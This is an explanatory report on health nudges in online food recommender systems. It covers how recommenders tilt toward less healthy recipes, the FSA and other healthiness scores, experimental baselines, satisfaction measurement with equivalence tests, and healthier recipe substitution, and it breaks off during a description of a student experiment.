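# Can nudges in online food recommenders lead people to healthier choices without lowering satisfaction?

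## Why do food recommenders favour unhealthy dishes, and what is a nudge?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees online. Recipe sites use one to fill the home page, online supermarkets to suggest products, and delivery apps to decide which restaurants and dishes come first. Nobody can look through every recipe, so some selection is necessary, and whoever designs it has some influence over what people cook and order. Public health researchers are interested in that influence. Forberger, Reisch and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention*, put adult obesity at up to 34% in some European countries and 40% in the United States, and argue that recommenders could help to prevent it. But food recommenders, as sites usually build them, seem to steer people slightly towards less healthy dishes.

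### How a recommender picks a dish

The simplest recommenders show everyone the recipes that the most people have rated. Most systems personalise their recommendations using a record of what each user likes, and *Food Recommender Systems* (Trattner and Elsweiler, 2017) surveys the ways of doing this. One early system broke recipes down into ingredients and scored new recipes by the ingredients they shared with dishes the user had liked, so someone who liked a few dishes with tomatoes was shown more dishes with tomatoes. A later version also lowered the scores of recipes with ingredients from dishes the user had disliked. Computer scientists call this approach content-based filtering.

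Collaborative filtering needs no information about the food. The software finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and recommends what they liked. If Anna and a few hundred strangers all gave the same lasagne five stars, and the strangers also loved a certain cheesecake, the software recommends the cheesecake to Anna without considering its butter or sugar. In knowledge-based systems, users state their needs (vegetarian, no nuts, ready in half an hour), and the software applies rules or looks for the closest match. Hybrid systems combine these methods.

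Only the knowledge-based method has an obvious way to account for health, and only if the user mentions it. The other methods aim solely to predict what the user will like, so they recommend fatty food to someone who likes it.

### How far the picks lean

In *Investigating the Healthiness of Internet-Sourced Recipes*, Trattner and Elsweiler (2017) analysed 60,983 recipes downloaded in July 2015 from Allrecipes.com, which then claimed to be the world's largest food-focused social network, along with users' ratings, comments and bookmarks. For the 58,263 recipes with nutrition figures, they calculated the FSA score, which runs from 4 (healthiest) to 12 (least healthy) and is based on the British traffic-light limits for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. The average was 8.13, and only 4% of recipes had the best possible score, so the recipes available to recommend were not especially healthy.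 MODUL University Vienna's *How healthy are online recipes really?* describes a companion comparison in which Allrecipes dishes did worse than both television chefs' recipes and supermarket ready meals.

Users rate the less healthy recipes in this collection slightly higher. Among recipes with at least a hundred ratings, the FSA score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average rating, 0.06 with the number of ratings and 0.10 with how positive the comments were, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper's discussion section claims that people bookmark the least healthy recipes most often, but this is doubtful because more bookmarks go with a healthier score in the regression that includes ratings, comments and bookmarks. Together, these three measures accounted for only about 4% of the variation in FSA scores, while the recipe's category on the site, such as desserts or soups,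 accounted for about 36%.

Even a weak tilt towards unhealthy recipes can matter, because a recommender shows only its top-ranked recipes. Trattner and Elsweiler used nine standard algorithms to recommend five recipes each to 4,791 active users, based on their ratings, from a pool of 1,963 much-rated recipes. On the FSA score, where higher means less healthy, the pool averaged about 8.5 and the recipes these users had rated averaged about 8.6. The most accurate algorithm's recommendations averaged 9.1, and a plain list of the most popular recipes averaged 9.0. All the algorithms except one that picked recipes at random recommended dishes less healthy than the user's own history, by between 0.04 and 0.64 points.

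The FSA score goes up by one when one of the four nutrients gets one colour worse, so a half-point increase means that, on average, one nutrient is one colour worse in every second recipe. The difference is small, but it is consistently in the same direction, and users meet it again with every new list. Part of the explanation may be that health-minded users are a minority. Trattner and Elsweiler cite an earlier study by Morgan Harvey and colleagues, who found one group of users that preferred healthy recipes and a larger group that did not care about health and usually liked the less healthy ones.

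These figures all come from one site, with mostly American users, more than a decade ago. They may not apply to other sites, since *On the predictability of the popularity of online recipes* (Trattner, Moesslang and Elsweiler, 2018) compared Allrecipes with the German portal Kochbar.de and found differences both in how people used the two sites and in the nutritional content of the food. *MealRec+* (Li and Tao, 2024) tested seven more modern algorithms, but also on Allrecipes data, using three-course meals assembled by computer from dishes the same user had reviewed within a set period. In the denser of its two datasets, six of the seven algorithms recommended meals slightly less healthy than the user's history, by 0.07 to 0.18 points, while the most accurate one recommended marginally healthier meals. In the sparser dataset, all seven recommended less healthy meals than the history, by less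 than 0.1 points. The recommendations were therefore still mostly less healthy than users' histories, but by a smaller margin than in the earlier findings, and a more accurate algorithm was not always a less healthy one.

Outsiders cannot run delivery apps' algorithms, so researchers record what the apps promote. *Unhealthy Food at Your Fingertips* (2022) covers 25,877 menu items from 374 popular outlets on Uber Eats in New Zealand. It classifies them using the Australian dietary guidelines, which call food outside the recommended food groups "discretionary". Discretionary items had twice the odds of a "most popular" tag and 1.7 times the odds of a photograph, compared with other items. *Hunger for Home Delivery* (2021) found an odds ratio of 2.5 for the tag in Sydney. *Combo Deals, Junk Meals*, a systematic review, covers nine studies from four countries, all of which found that unhealthy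 food was displayed more prominently. The tag may be based on customers' orders, in which case the app reflects a preference rather than creating one, but a snapshot of menus cannot show whether this is so.

The share of unhealthy dishes among an app's recommendations cannot show whether the app favours them unless it is compared with the share on the whole menu. *Benchmarking online food delivery applications against menu labelling laws* reports that 76% of 452 items, nearly all of them from the "picked for you" sections of Uber Eats, were discretionary. But 80% of all the items on the Sydney menus were discretionary too. The outlets differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

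### Nudges

If the order of a list can steer people toward unhealthy dishes, a different order might steer them toward healthier ones. This is the idea of a nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular with their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) quotes their definition of choice architecture as "the environment in which people make decisions". A nudge is any feature of that environment that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Moving the fruit to the front of a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning sugar or discounting apples is not. Thaler and Sunstein also want a nudge to benefit the person who receives it, so on a strict reading a "most popular" tag that helps a restaurant sell more burgers does not qualify, although it works in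 the same way.

A digital nudge is a nudge on a screen. Some definitions cover only interface elements, such as a preselected box. Wider ones include the choice of content, which makes recommenders nudges already. Jesse and Jannach point out that a recommender shows only a small part of the catalogue and favours the items it lists first. They add that no presentation is entirely neutral, since every list has a top. So the no-nudge baseline in the experiments, where people use the same system without the nudge, still influences their choices. It is usually the ordinary page, with whatever bias that has.

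The condition that a nudge forbids nothing is also somewhat hard to apply. A site that deletes every high-sugar recipe from a user's results removes options, and Jesse and Jannach note that this kind of filtering breaks the principle of free choice. Moving the same recipes to page nine technically keeps them available, but hardly any users will see them there.

A boost teaches people a skill they can use elsewhere, such as how to read a nutrition label, whereas a nudge changes the page. A row of coloured lights next to a recipe is a nudge, but adding a short lesson on what the colours mean and what the limits are brings it closer to a boost. One way to tell them apart is to check whether people still choose better once the label is removed.

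### Implicit and explicit, head and heart

For food recommenders, the most useful distinction between nudges is whether they give the user health information. Explicit nudges do, through a label, a warning or an explanation. Implicit nudges instead change the order of dishes, improve a photograph, preselect an item or draw on a healthier selection without telling the user. They can influence people who do not care about health or would resent a lecture, but they also work without people knowing, which is a reason to worry about them.

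Authors use "explicit" and "implicit" inconsistently. Jesse and Jannach call a nudge explicit when it visibly highlights an item, so they would count a coloured frame around a salad as explicit even if it didn't mention health, whereas this report calls it implicit. *Effects of a Nudging Cue Targeting Food Choice in a University Cafeteria* makes a similar distinction between nudges that act on automatic thinking, such as serving a side salad by default instead of fries, and nudges that prompt reflection, such as information about the food. The two distinctions mostly match, but people can also react to a red traffic-light label without reflecting much.

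In *Which Healthy Eating Nudges Work Best?*, an analysis of field experiments, Romain Cadario and Pierre Chandon distinguish three kinds of healthy eating nudge. Cognitive nudges work through what people know or notice, affective nudges work through how they feel, and behavioural nudges change what people do without trying to change their minds. They divide these into seven types, which Chandon illustrates in a popular article of the same title for INSEAD Knowledge. Most of his examples come from canteens and shops, but they have fairly clear counterparts on a screen.

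| Class | Type | Example in a canteen or shop | Possible counterpart in a recommender | Implicit or explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Descriptive label | A calorie count | Calories under the recipe title | Explicit |
| Cognitive | Evaluative label | Traffic-light colours or a smiley face | The same, next to each dish | Explicit |
| Cognitive | Visibility | Healthy option in the centre of the shelf | Healthy dish at the top of the list | Implicit |
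| Affective | Healthy eating call | A sign urging a fresh choice | A message urging a healthier dish | Explicit |
| Affective | Pleasure appeal | "Twisted citrus-glazed carrots" | A better photograph or description | Implicit |
| Behavioural | Convenience | Healthy food early in the cafeteria line, pre-cut fruit | A healthy dish already in the basket | Implicit |
| Behavioural | Size | Smaller plates or portions | A smaller portion as the default | Implicit |

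The two classifications group nudges differently. Moving a dish up the list counts as cognitive because it makes people aware of the dish, even though it gives them no information about health. In the field experiments, behavioural nudges had the largest effects on average, but a cafeteria tray and a search result are different enough that this ranking of nudge types may not hold online.

There is little direct evidence on nudging in recommenders. Jesse and Jannach counted 87 nudging mechanisms in the literature and found that researchers had tried only a small part of them in recommenders. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) still treats this as an open gap. Forberger and colleagues searched databases up to October 2023 and found 68 articles that tested recommenders or digital nudges for preventing obesity on real people, but only two articles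 combined the two approaches. *Integrating Digital Food Nudges and Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of food recommenders, concludes that their direct influence on healthier choices has been limited so far.

### What would count as a yes

A nudge leads people to healthier choices without lowering satisfaction if they choose healthier dishes than they would have without it and are no less pleased with what they chose. Either can happen without the other. A site that showed only steamed vegetables would probably improve the choices of everyone who stayed but annoy most of them. A tiny green leaf in the corner of the page might annoy nobody but have no effect on what people choose.

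To test whether a nudge leads to healthier choices without lowering satisfaction, an experiment needs to compare people who get the nudge with people who use the same system without it. If 60% of people pick a healthy recipe from a new ranking, the ranking has worked only if fewer than 60% would have picked one from the old ranking. If they rate their satisfaction at 4 out of 5, that is a good result if people with the old ranking also give 4, but it means lower satisfaction if those people give 4.5. The experiment should assign people to the two versions at random, because people who seek out a healthy version of a site are likely to differ from those who do not.

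Testing a recommender against past ratings is no substitute for asking people about its recommendations. In the Allrecipes experiment, random picks produced the healthiest lists but were by far the worst at predicting ratings. They scored 0.003 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and even the best algorithm scored only 0.040. Users would probably dislike the random lists, but Trattner and Elsweiler had only data on past behaviour. They left it to later user studies to establish when people notice that a site is giving up accuracy for health.

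## How are healthiness and satisfaction measured against a baseline without a nudge?

Researchers compare a nudged page with an ordinary one by measuring how healthy people's choices are and how satisfied people are with them. Recipe experiments usually measure healthiness with the FSA score, and they measure satisfaction with a short questionnaire. The decisions researchers make about either measure can make a nudge look better or worse than it is.

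### Calculating the FSA score

The score comes from the traffic-light labels on British food packaging, which Clarke (2026), in *Front of pack labelling around the world*, describes as a voluntary scheme dating from 2006. Manufacturers colour each nutrient according to its amount in 100 g of the food, using the current limits in the Department of Health and Food Standards Agency's *Guide to creating a front of pack (FoP) nutrition label* (2016). Researchers give 1 point for green, 2 for amber and 3 for red, then add up the points for the four nutrients. Trattner and Elsweiler trace this method to a 2009 paper by Sacks, Rayner and Swinburn.

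| Nutrient | Green, 1 point (per 100 g) | Amber, 2 points (per 100 g) | Red, 3 points (per 100 g) | Also red if one portion contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | Up to 3.0 g | Over 3.0 g, up to 17.5 g | Over 17.5 g | Over 21 g |
| Saturated fat | Up to 1.5 g | Over 1.5 g, up to 5.0 g | Over 5.0 g | Over 6.0 g |
| Total sugars | Up to 5.0 g | Over 5.0 g, up to 22.5 g | Over 22.5 g | Over 27 g |
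| Salt | Up to 0.3 g | Over 0.3 g, up to 1.5 g | Over 1.5 g | Over 1.8 g |

The last column applies only to portions over 100 g, where it overrides the others. Its limits are 30% of the most that an average adult should eat in a day (70 g of fat, 20 g of saturated fat, 90 g of sugars and 6 g of salt). Without this rule, a very large plate of moderately salty food would still be rated amber. Drinks have separate limits, most of them half those for food.

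*Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Visual Attractiveness* (Starke, Willemsen and Trattner, 2021) lists the nutrients of the 32 Allrecipes dishes in its experiment, so anyone can check the scores. The fusilli with broccoli has 0.78 g of fat, 0.12 g of saturated fat, 5.64 g of sugar and 0.03 g of salt per 100 g. Sugar is just inside the amber range (2 points) and the rest are green (1 point each), so the dish scores 5, as in the paper.

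Per 100 g, the Cajun burgers have 17.20 g of fat (just within amber), 6.05 g of saturated fat (red), 0.70 g of sugar (green) and 1.07 g of salt (amber). The ratings add up to 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8, but the paper gives a score of 9. The extra point seems to come from the portion rule. A burger heavier than about 122 g contains more than 21 g of fat, which turns the fat rating red and raises the score to 9. Above about 168 g, it would also contain more than 1.8 g of salt and score 10. The published 9 therefore fits a burger between those weights, which is an ordinary size.

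The scores of the unhealthy dishes in this experiment depend heavily on the portion rule. All 16 dishes that Starke and colleagues class as healthy get their published scores from the 100 g limits alone, but 13 of the 16 unhealthy dishes reach theirs only if some portion limits apply too. Without the portion limits, seven of those 13 would score 7, the same as two of the "healthy" burgers.

On a recipe site, though, the portion size depends on how many servings the recipe lists. The tomato bacon salad in the same table scores 7 under the 100 g limits but 10 in the paper, which implies a portion of more than about 183 g. If the person who uploaded the recipe had divided the salad into 140 g portions, it would score 7. A researcher who leaves out the portion rule will also score the same food lower than one who applies it.

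Because the colours depend on fixed limits, dishes with very different amounts of fat can get the same colour and score. The salad of endive, beet and arugula has 39.31 g of fat per 100 g and the pasta with salami and peas has 17.68 g, yet both are red for fat and both score 9. The colours are based on total sugars, so the sugar in milk or raisins counts the same as the sugar in a biscuit. Fat from nuts or oily fish also counts like any other fat. The Department of Health and Food Standards Agency do not assign a colour to calories, and fibre, vitamins and vegetables do not improve a dish's score.

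Scores from different years may not match either, because the colour thresholds have changed. The *Front of pack nutritional signpost labelling technical guidance (2007)* set the threshold for red at more than 20 g per 100 g for fat and more than 15 g for sugar. A sauce with 18 g of each per 100 g was therefore amber for fat and red for sugar in 2007, but is now red for fat and amber for sugar. *Estimating the Healthiness of Internet Recipes* (Trattner, Elsweiler and Howard, 2017) used a modified version of the 2007 rules, so its colours are not directly comparable with those in newer experiments.

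### What other health scores catch and miss

Researchers could choose a different yardstick, since, as *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems (2024)* notes, the field has no agreed standard for how healthy a recipe is. The main alternative in recipe research is the WHO score, which runs from 0 to 7 and where higher is healthier, the opposite of the FSA score. It comes from the World Health Organization's goals for a day's food. A dish gets a point for each of these it meets:

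- protein provides 10–15% of the energy
- carbohydrate provides 55–75%
- sugar provides less than 10%
- fat provides 15–30%
- saturated fat provides less than 10%
- there is more than 3.0 g of fibre per megajoule (about 240 kcal)
- there is less than 0.2 g of sodium per megajoule

The WHO score includes fibre, unlike the FSA score, and doesn't depend on portion size. But its goals suit a day's food better than a single dish. Trattner and colleagues found that only 6 of 5,237 main dishes from Allrecipes met all seven goals, and the average dish met 1.76. Protein supplied a median 23% of the energy, so most dishes had too much protein to meet that goal, though someone could balance this over the day by eating bread at breakfast.

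The FSA and WHO scores rate an apple very differently. According to the US government figures that Trattner and Elsweiler reproduce, 100 g of apple has 52 kcal, 0.17 g of fat, 0.26 g of protein and 10.39 g of sugar. Under the FSA limits, sugar is amber and everything else is green, so an apple scores 5, the same as the fusilli. It misses the WHO goals for sugar (about 80% of its energy), carbohydrate (too much), and protein and fat (too little of both). It meets only those for saturated fat, fibre and sodium, so it scores 3 out of 7. That is well above the average main dish, but low for a food that most nutritionists would consider healthy.

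Nutri-Score, the French label with five colours and the letters A to E, gives a food one overall grade. EUFIC's *Front-of-pack nutrition labelling* distinguishes this kind of label from those that show each nutrient separately. A food loses marks for calories, sugars, saturated fat and salt, and regains some for fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables. Unlike the FSA score, Nutri-Score therefore rewards good ingredients. But a person who needs to avoid salt can't tell from a C whether salt lowered the grade, and the grade doesn't account for how much someone eats.

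The Healthy Eating Index measures how closely a diet follows the US government's dietary guidelines, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation (2026)*. It covers the balance between food groups, which is closer to what matters for health. It is less useful for recommenders because a single meal doesn't have to contain every food group, so it fits a week's shopping better than one recipe. As of 2017, Trattner and Elsweiler knew of no food recommender project that had used it.

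None of these measures is complete. Food Compass 2.0, which *Semantic Nutrition Estimation (2025)* uses, scores food in nine areas, including vitamins, minerals, additives and processing, but it needs far more data than a recipe page usually has. *Estimating Glycemic Impact of Cooking Recipes via Online Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning (2019)* compared FSA scores with crowd workers' judgements of how suitable 990 recipes were for diabetics. The correlation was only 0.189, and the recipes that workers judged better for diabetics had slightly worse FSA scores, because they did better on sugar but worse on the other nutrients. The FSA score ignores starch, which probably explains part of this mismatch, so a nudge towards lower FSA scores might do little for a diabetic.

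Flaws in a healthiness score matter less when people in both conditions choose from the same dishes, because the scoring errors are the same in both conditions, but they matter more when the nudge itself uses the score. If a site ranks recipes by FSA score and researchers then judge people's choices by FSA score, flaws in the score can make the nudge look more effective than it is. Reporting a second measure, such as the WHO score or grams of fibre and salt, would be an easy check.

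### One dish, several likes or a whole basket

Once dishes have scores, researchers have to decide which ones to count, and the simplest option is to count only the dish each person picks. Starke and colleagues asked people to search for a burger, curry, pasta or salad and choose the recipe they liked most from eight. In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues (2025) showed people six recipes and asked which they found most appealing and would consider trying at home. Having exactly one dish per participant makes the averages easy to compare, but it means that even people who would have closed the page on a real site have to pick something.

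Some studies count the share of people who choose a "healthy" dish instead of averaging the scores. Shares are easier to understand, but they depend on the cutoff the researchers choose. El Majjodi and colleagues call a recipe healthy if it scores below 7. Starke and colleagues use 6 or lower for curries, pasta and salads, but 7 or lower for burgers, because so few burgers score lower than that. A butter bean burger with a score of 7 is therefore healthy in Starke's study but would not be in El Majjodi's.

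Other systems let people like or reject as many dishes as they want. *Yum-me (2016)*, a meal recommender that learns people's tastes from food photographs, raised the acceptance rate of its healthy meals by 42.63% in a study of 60 people, compared with a system that used an ordinary preference survey. This increase is relative, so readers also need the two acceptance rates to interpret it. It could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%.

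A shopping basket is a closer measure of what people eat. *Behavioral Spillovers from Promoting Healthier Consumer Choices* (Barløse, Eliaz and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment with about 10,000 customers of an online grocery platform. For four months, a random half of them saw a pop-up offering a healthier substitute whenever they added certain less healthy products. Researchers who looked only at the swapped product would miss a shopper who accepts the low-fat yoghurt and then adds a cake. They also have to compare everyone in the pop-up group, including shoppers who dismissed every pop-up, with everyone in the other group, because people who accept healthy swaps were probably buying healthier food anyway.

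The healthiness score of a meal or basket depends on how its items are weighted. In *MealRec+*, Li and colleagues average the scores of a meal's three courses, so a light soup counts as much as a large main dish. In a basket, a jar of salt would count as much as a sack of potatoes unless researchers weighted the products by mass or calories.

Recommender researchers also measure the healthiness of what the system shows. Trattner and Elsweiler call the difference in healthiness between a user's history and the recommendations ΔFSA, which is positive when the recommendations are healthier. Their printed formula adds up the scores, so it needs averages instead if the two lists differ in length. Even with averages, ΔFSA doesn't measure which recommendations people chose.

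### Baselines

The size of a nudge's effect depends on the baseline page it is compared with. In Starke and colleagues' experiment, the baseline listed the recipes by their average user rating on Allrecipes, with the original photographs, which resembles a real site with a popularity ranking. But each list had four healthy and four unhealthy dishes, an even split that would be rare in real search results.

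The paper gives every dish's score, so participants' choices can also be compared with random clicking. Someone who clicked at random on all four lists would average 7.34. Participants averaged about 8.1 on the ordinary page, so they chose less healthy dishes than random clicking would, because of the ranking, their tastes or both. A nudge can lower the average to the random level without making anyone prefer healthy food.

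El Majjodi and colleagues used a stricter baseline to test labels and explanations. All participants got a personalised list with three healthy and three unhealthy recipes, and the baseline group saw it without any added information. If the study had compared a personalised list with labels to a popularity list without them, it couldn't have shown whether the labels or the personalisation made the difference. The design isolates the effect of the labels, but it can't show whether the whole system does better than the site people use now.

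A control group that gets no nudge, such as the shoppers who never saw the pop-up, provides the baseline. People in this group shop as usual, so the comparison accounts for seasons, price changes and whatever else happens during the four months. Measuring everyone before and after a redesign would not, because if salads sold better after a redesign in May, summer might be the reason.

Researchers also have to decide whether each person sees one version of the page or several. Starke and colleagues used a within-subject design, in which 239 people each did four searches, one in each of four versions of the page. This compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people like healthy food more than others or agree with every survey statement. El Majjodi and colleagues used a between-subject design, splitting 240 people into four groups of 60 that each saw only one version.

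A within-subject design needs fewer people. Starke and colleagues calculated that 160 would be enough to detect a small to medium effect, while El Majjodi and colleagues needed 171 for a medium one. But people may notice the changes between pages and guess what the researchers want, and a good list can make the next one look worse. Shuffling the order spreads these effects evenly but doesn't remove them. Starke and colleagues also had to use a different kind of dish for each search, because repeating the same search four times would be unrealistic, so they paired dishes and page versions at random.

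The two designs measure satisfaction slightly differently, because only people who see both pages can compare them and miss something that one of them lacks. A customer whose usual site has just changed is more like the people who see both.

### When the average improves but the choices don't

The average score of liked dishes is an unreliable measure, because two things other than healthier tastes can improve it. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each person sees 20 recipes. For simplicity, every healthy recipe has an FSA score of 5 and every unhealthy one a score of 9.

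| Invented example | Ordinary page | Same recipes with a stern health warning | No warning, but more healthy recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy / unhealthy recipes shown | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Healthy recipes liked | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Unhealthy recipes liked | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| All recipes liked | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Average FSA score of liked recipes | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

With the warning, the average healthiness of the liked recipes improves by a full point, but people like only four recipes instead of ten. A paper that reported only the average would make the warning look like a success. The warning has put people off healthy recipes as well as unhealthy ones, with healthy likes falling from five to three and unhealthy likes from five to one. If people then cook less at home and order more takeaways, they may end up eating worse.

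On the page with more healthy recipes, the average improves even further although people's tastes are exactly the same. They still like half of the healthy recipes and half of the unhealthy ones, as on the ordinary page. They now like eight healthy recipes instead of five, which is a real gain, but it comes from the selection of recipes. If the designers added a label at the same time, the label would wrongly be credited with the gain.

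To rule out both mistakes, a study has to report the same figures for the nudged page and the baseline. These are the average healthiness of the dishes displayed and of those chosen or liked, the number of likes or orders per person (counting people who chose nothing), and separate acceptance rates for healthy and unhealthy dishes. The study also has to report satisfaction scores, with the number of people and how much their answers varied. When people must choose from a fixed list, the displayed dishes and the number of choices are the same in every condition, so the average healthiness score of the chosen dishes is a safer measure.

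### Asking people how satisfied they are

Clicks and views are a poor measure of satisfaction. Starke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people watched more videos when a recommender did not personalise its suggestions, but were more satisfied when it did. Presumably they watched some of the extra videos while searching for one they liked.

Researchers measure satisfaction by asking people about it. After each search, Starke and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Four were about the list, such as "The list of recipes was attractive", and four were about the chosen dish, such as "I think I would enjoy eating the chosen recipe". Several statements are better than one because a single answer depends a lot on wording and on how carefully someone reads.

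Factor analysis tests whether the statements measure the same thing. It estimates a hidden quantity, such as satisfaction, that would explain why certain answers rise and fall together. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researchers specify which statements should belong together, then test whether the answers fit. Each statement gets a loading between −1 and 1, which shows how closely it follows the hidden quantity. "The list of recipes was attractive" had a loading of 0.874. Squaring that gives 0.76, so satisfaction accounts for about 76% of the variation in answers to it. "I did not like the list of recipes" had a loading of −0.849, which is negative because satisfied people disagree with it.

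Two common checks build on this. The average of the squared loadings should be above 0.5, and Cronbach's alpha, which is higher the more consistently people answer related statements, should be above 0.7. Starke and colleagues got 0.72 and 0.90, but only after dropping three statements and combining two measures. They had meant to measure the attractiveness of the list separately from satisfaction with the dish, but the answers were too similar to tell them apart. Their final "user satisfaction" combines three statements about the list with two about the dish, so it is broader than choice satisfaction, which is how pleased people are with the dish they picked.

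El Majjodi and colleagues measured choice satisfaction separately, using three statements about whether people liked the recipe, expected to prepare it and thought it fit their preferences. They also asked how difficult the choice was and how much effort it took, but dropped those answers because they failed the consistency checks. So we can't tell from their study whether labels make choosing more tiring, which is one plausible way a nudge could annoy people. In both experiments people judged dishes they had not cooked, so "satisfied" means they expected to like them.

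These questionnaires are based on a framework by the recommender researchers Bart Knijnenburg and Martijn Willemsen. *A pragmatic procedure to support the user-centric evaluation of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and Kobsa, 2011) sets out a practical version of it. In slides for ACM RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, Willemsen separates three kinds of evidence: accuracy on past data, behaviour such as clicks and purchases, and people's own reports of their experience. In the framework, a feature of the system, such as a label, changes how people perceive the page, which changes their experience, and experience and behaviour affect each other. Personal traits, such as knowledge of food, can matter at any point. Researchers draw these links as arrows in a diagram and estimate the strength of each with structural equation modelling, which combines factor analysis with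 regression.

In a study by El Majjodi and colleagues, for example, traffic-light labels raised people's sense that they understood the recipes (coefficient 0.288), and understanding went with higher choice satisfaction (0.555). The indirect effect of the labels on satisfaction is therefore 0.288 × 0.555 = 0.16. This helps to explain why a label might please people. However, people answered the questions on understanding and satisfaction in the same sitting, so someone in a good mood may have given high marks to both. The indirect effect also covers only one path, while a comparison with the baseline needs the overall difference in satisfaction between people with and without labels.

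### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

When a study finds no significant difference in satisfaction from the baseline, the nudge may have no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Many studies nonetheless conclude that the nudge leaves satisfaction unchanged. A significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the nudge had no effect. With ten participants, few differences are significant, so recruiting fewer people makes a harmful nudge more likely to appear harmless.

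In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose they choose 0.25 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, which is how much the average would fall if one person in four ticked one box lower. The numbers in the next two studies are invented, and both studies have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, of 0.9.

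In a small study with 100 people per group, average satisfaction is 3.90 on the ordinary page and 3.75 with the nudge, a drop of 0.15. The standard error, which indicates how far the measured difference might be off by chance, is 0.9 × √(2/100) = 0.127. The drop is 0.15 / 0.127 = 1.2 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2, so it is not significant (p = 0.24). But the study can't rule out a drop as large as the margin of 0.25. To do that, the result would have to be at least 1.65 standard errors away from −0.25, and it is only (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.127 = 0.8 standard errors away. The plausible range (the 90% confidence interval) goes from a drop of 0.36 to a rise of 0.06.

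In a larger study with 400 people per group, satisfaction falls from 3.90 to 3.85. The standard error is 0.064, and the drop of 0.05 is again not significant (p = 0.43). But the result is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.064 = 3.1 standard errors from the lower margin and (0.25 + 0.05) / 0.064 = 4.7 from the upper margin. Both are well over 1.65, so the data rule out a change of 0.25 in either direction. The smaller study also found no significant difference in satisfaction, but only the larger one shows that satisfaction stayed about the same.

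If the only concern is that a nudge lowers satisfaction, researchers need to test only the lower side, which is called a non-inferiority test. Either way, they should justify the margin and fix it before they see the data, because any result can pass if the margin is wide enough. Sample size also limits how small the margin can be. With the same standard deviation of 0.9, groups of 60, like those of El Majjodi and colleagues, could not pass a test with a margin of 0.25 even if the two averages were identical.

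Starke and colleagues ran equivalence tests on satisfaction, which favoured no change, but their results section does not state the margin. Judging by their other figures, they must have used a margin of roughly 0.2 or more, on a satisfaction score with a standard deviation of about 0.9, to get their p-values below 0.001. Their data would also have supported a tighter margin of about 0.12 at the 5% level. Satisfaction could still have dropped by less than that, though a site's owner would find such a drop hard to notice.

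## Will people accept a healthier version of the dish they wanted?

If a recommender predicts that someone will like a creamy pasta, it could show them a leaner creamy pasta instead. Researchers call this substitution. It might make choices healthier without lowering satisfaction, because people still get roughly the dish they wanted. It only works if the site has a healthier dish that is similar enough and people are willing to choose it.

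### Finding a similar but healthier dish

Software can substitute a single ingredient, a whole recipe or a packaged product. *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (2025) describes systems that look for healthier ingredients, for instance by comparing nutrition figures within a class of foods. It also notes that researchers' definitions of "healthier" seem subjective.

*Translating Dietary Standards into Healthy Meals with Minimal Substitutions* (2026) used a computer to replace one, two or three foods in a meal. At the best balance of nutrition and cost, one replacement improved nutrition by 5.7% and cut the cost by 19.4%, while three improved nutrition by 10.7% and cut the cost by 32.9%. But the more foods the computer could replace, the more often it used foods from a different category, so the healthiest meals were probably the least like the originals. The gains were calculated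 without anyone choosing or eating the meals.

Elsweiler, Trattner and Harvey (2017), in *Exploiting Food Choice Biases for Healthier Recipe Recommendation*, tried to replace whole recipes with similar, healthier ones, using the 58,263 Allrecipes dishes that had nutrition figures. To measure how similar two recipes were, they listed each ingredient's share of each dish and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 0 when the recipes have no ingredients in common and 1 when they have the same ingredients in the same proportions.

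For example, suppose one dish is 50% pasta, 30% cheese and 20% cream, and another is 50% pasta, 20% cheese and 30% milk. Multiplying the two shares of each common ingredient and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.31. The similarity is this sum divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Both lengths are √0.38, so the similarity is 0.31 / 0.38 ≈ 0.82.

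Elsweiler and colleagues treated a similarity of 0.8 as a close match, so these two dishes would qualify. But the measure treats milk and cream as completely different ingredients, so the similarity would still be 0.82 if the second dish contained 30% cod instead of milk.

Only about 0.2% of all pairs of recipes reached 0.8, but in such a large collection that gives each recipe an average of 116 close matches. The average grows in proportion to the collection, so a site with 1,000 recipes would have about 1.8 matches per recipe, and a site needs at least 555 recipes to average one match per recipe. A site with several versions of banana bread probably has far more matches for it than for an unusual dish.

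A closely matched recipe may be only slightly healthier. Matched recipes typically differed by 1 point on the FSA score, although at least a quarter of the pairs differed by 2 points or more. Their fat content typically differed by 3.11 g per 100 g, which for an average portion is about 6% of the daily maximum. Users' ratings were almost unrelated to healthiness within these pairs (a correlation of 0.03), so the healthier dish was usually about as well liked as the other.

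### Can people tell which dish has more fat?

Substitution will fail if people recognise the leaner dish and dislike it for being lean. Elsweiler and colleagues tested this with 107 information science students. Each student saw only the titles and main photographs of ten pairs of closely matched recipes, where one recipe in each pair had at least twice as much fat as the other. For each pair, they chose the more appealing recipe, guessed which had more fat, and named the information that most influenced their guess.

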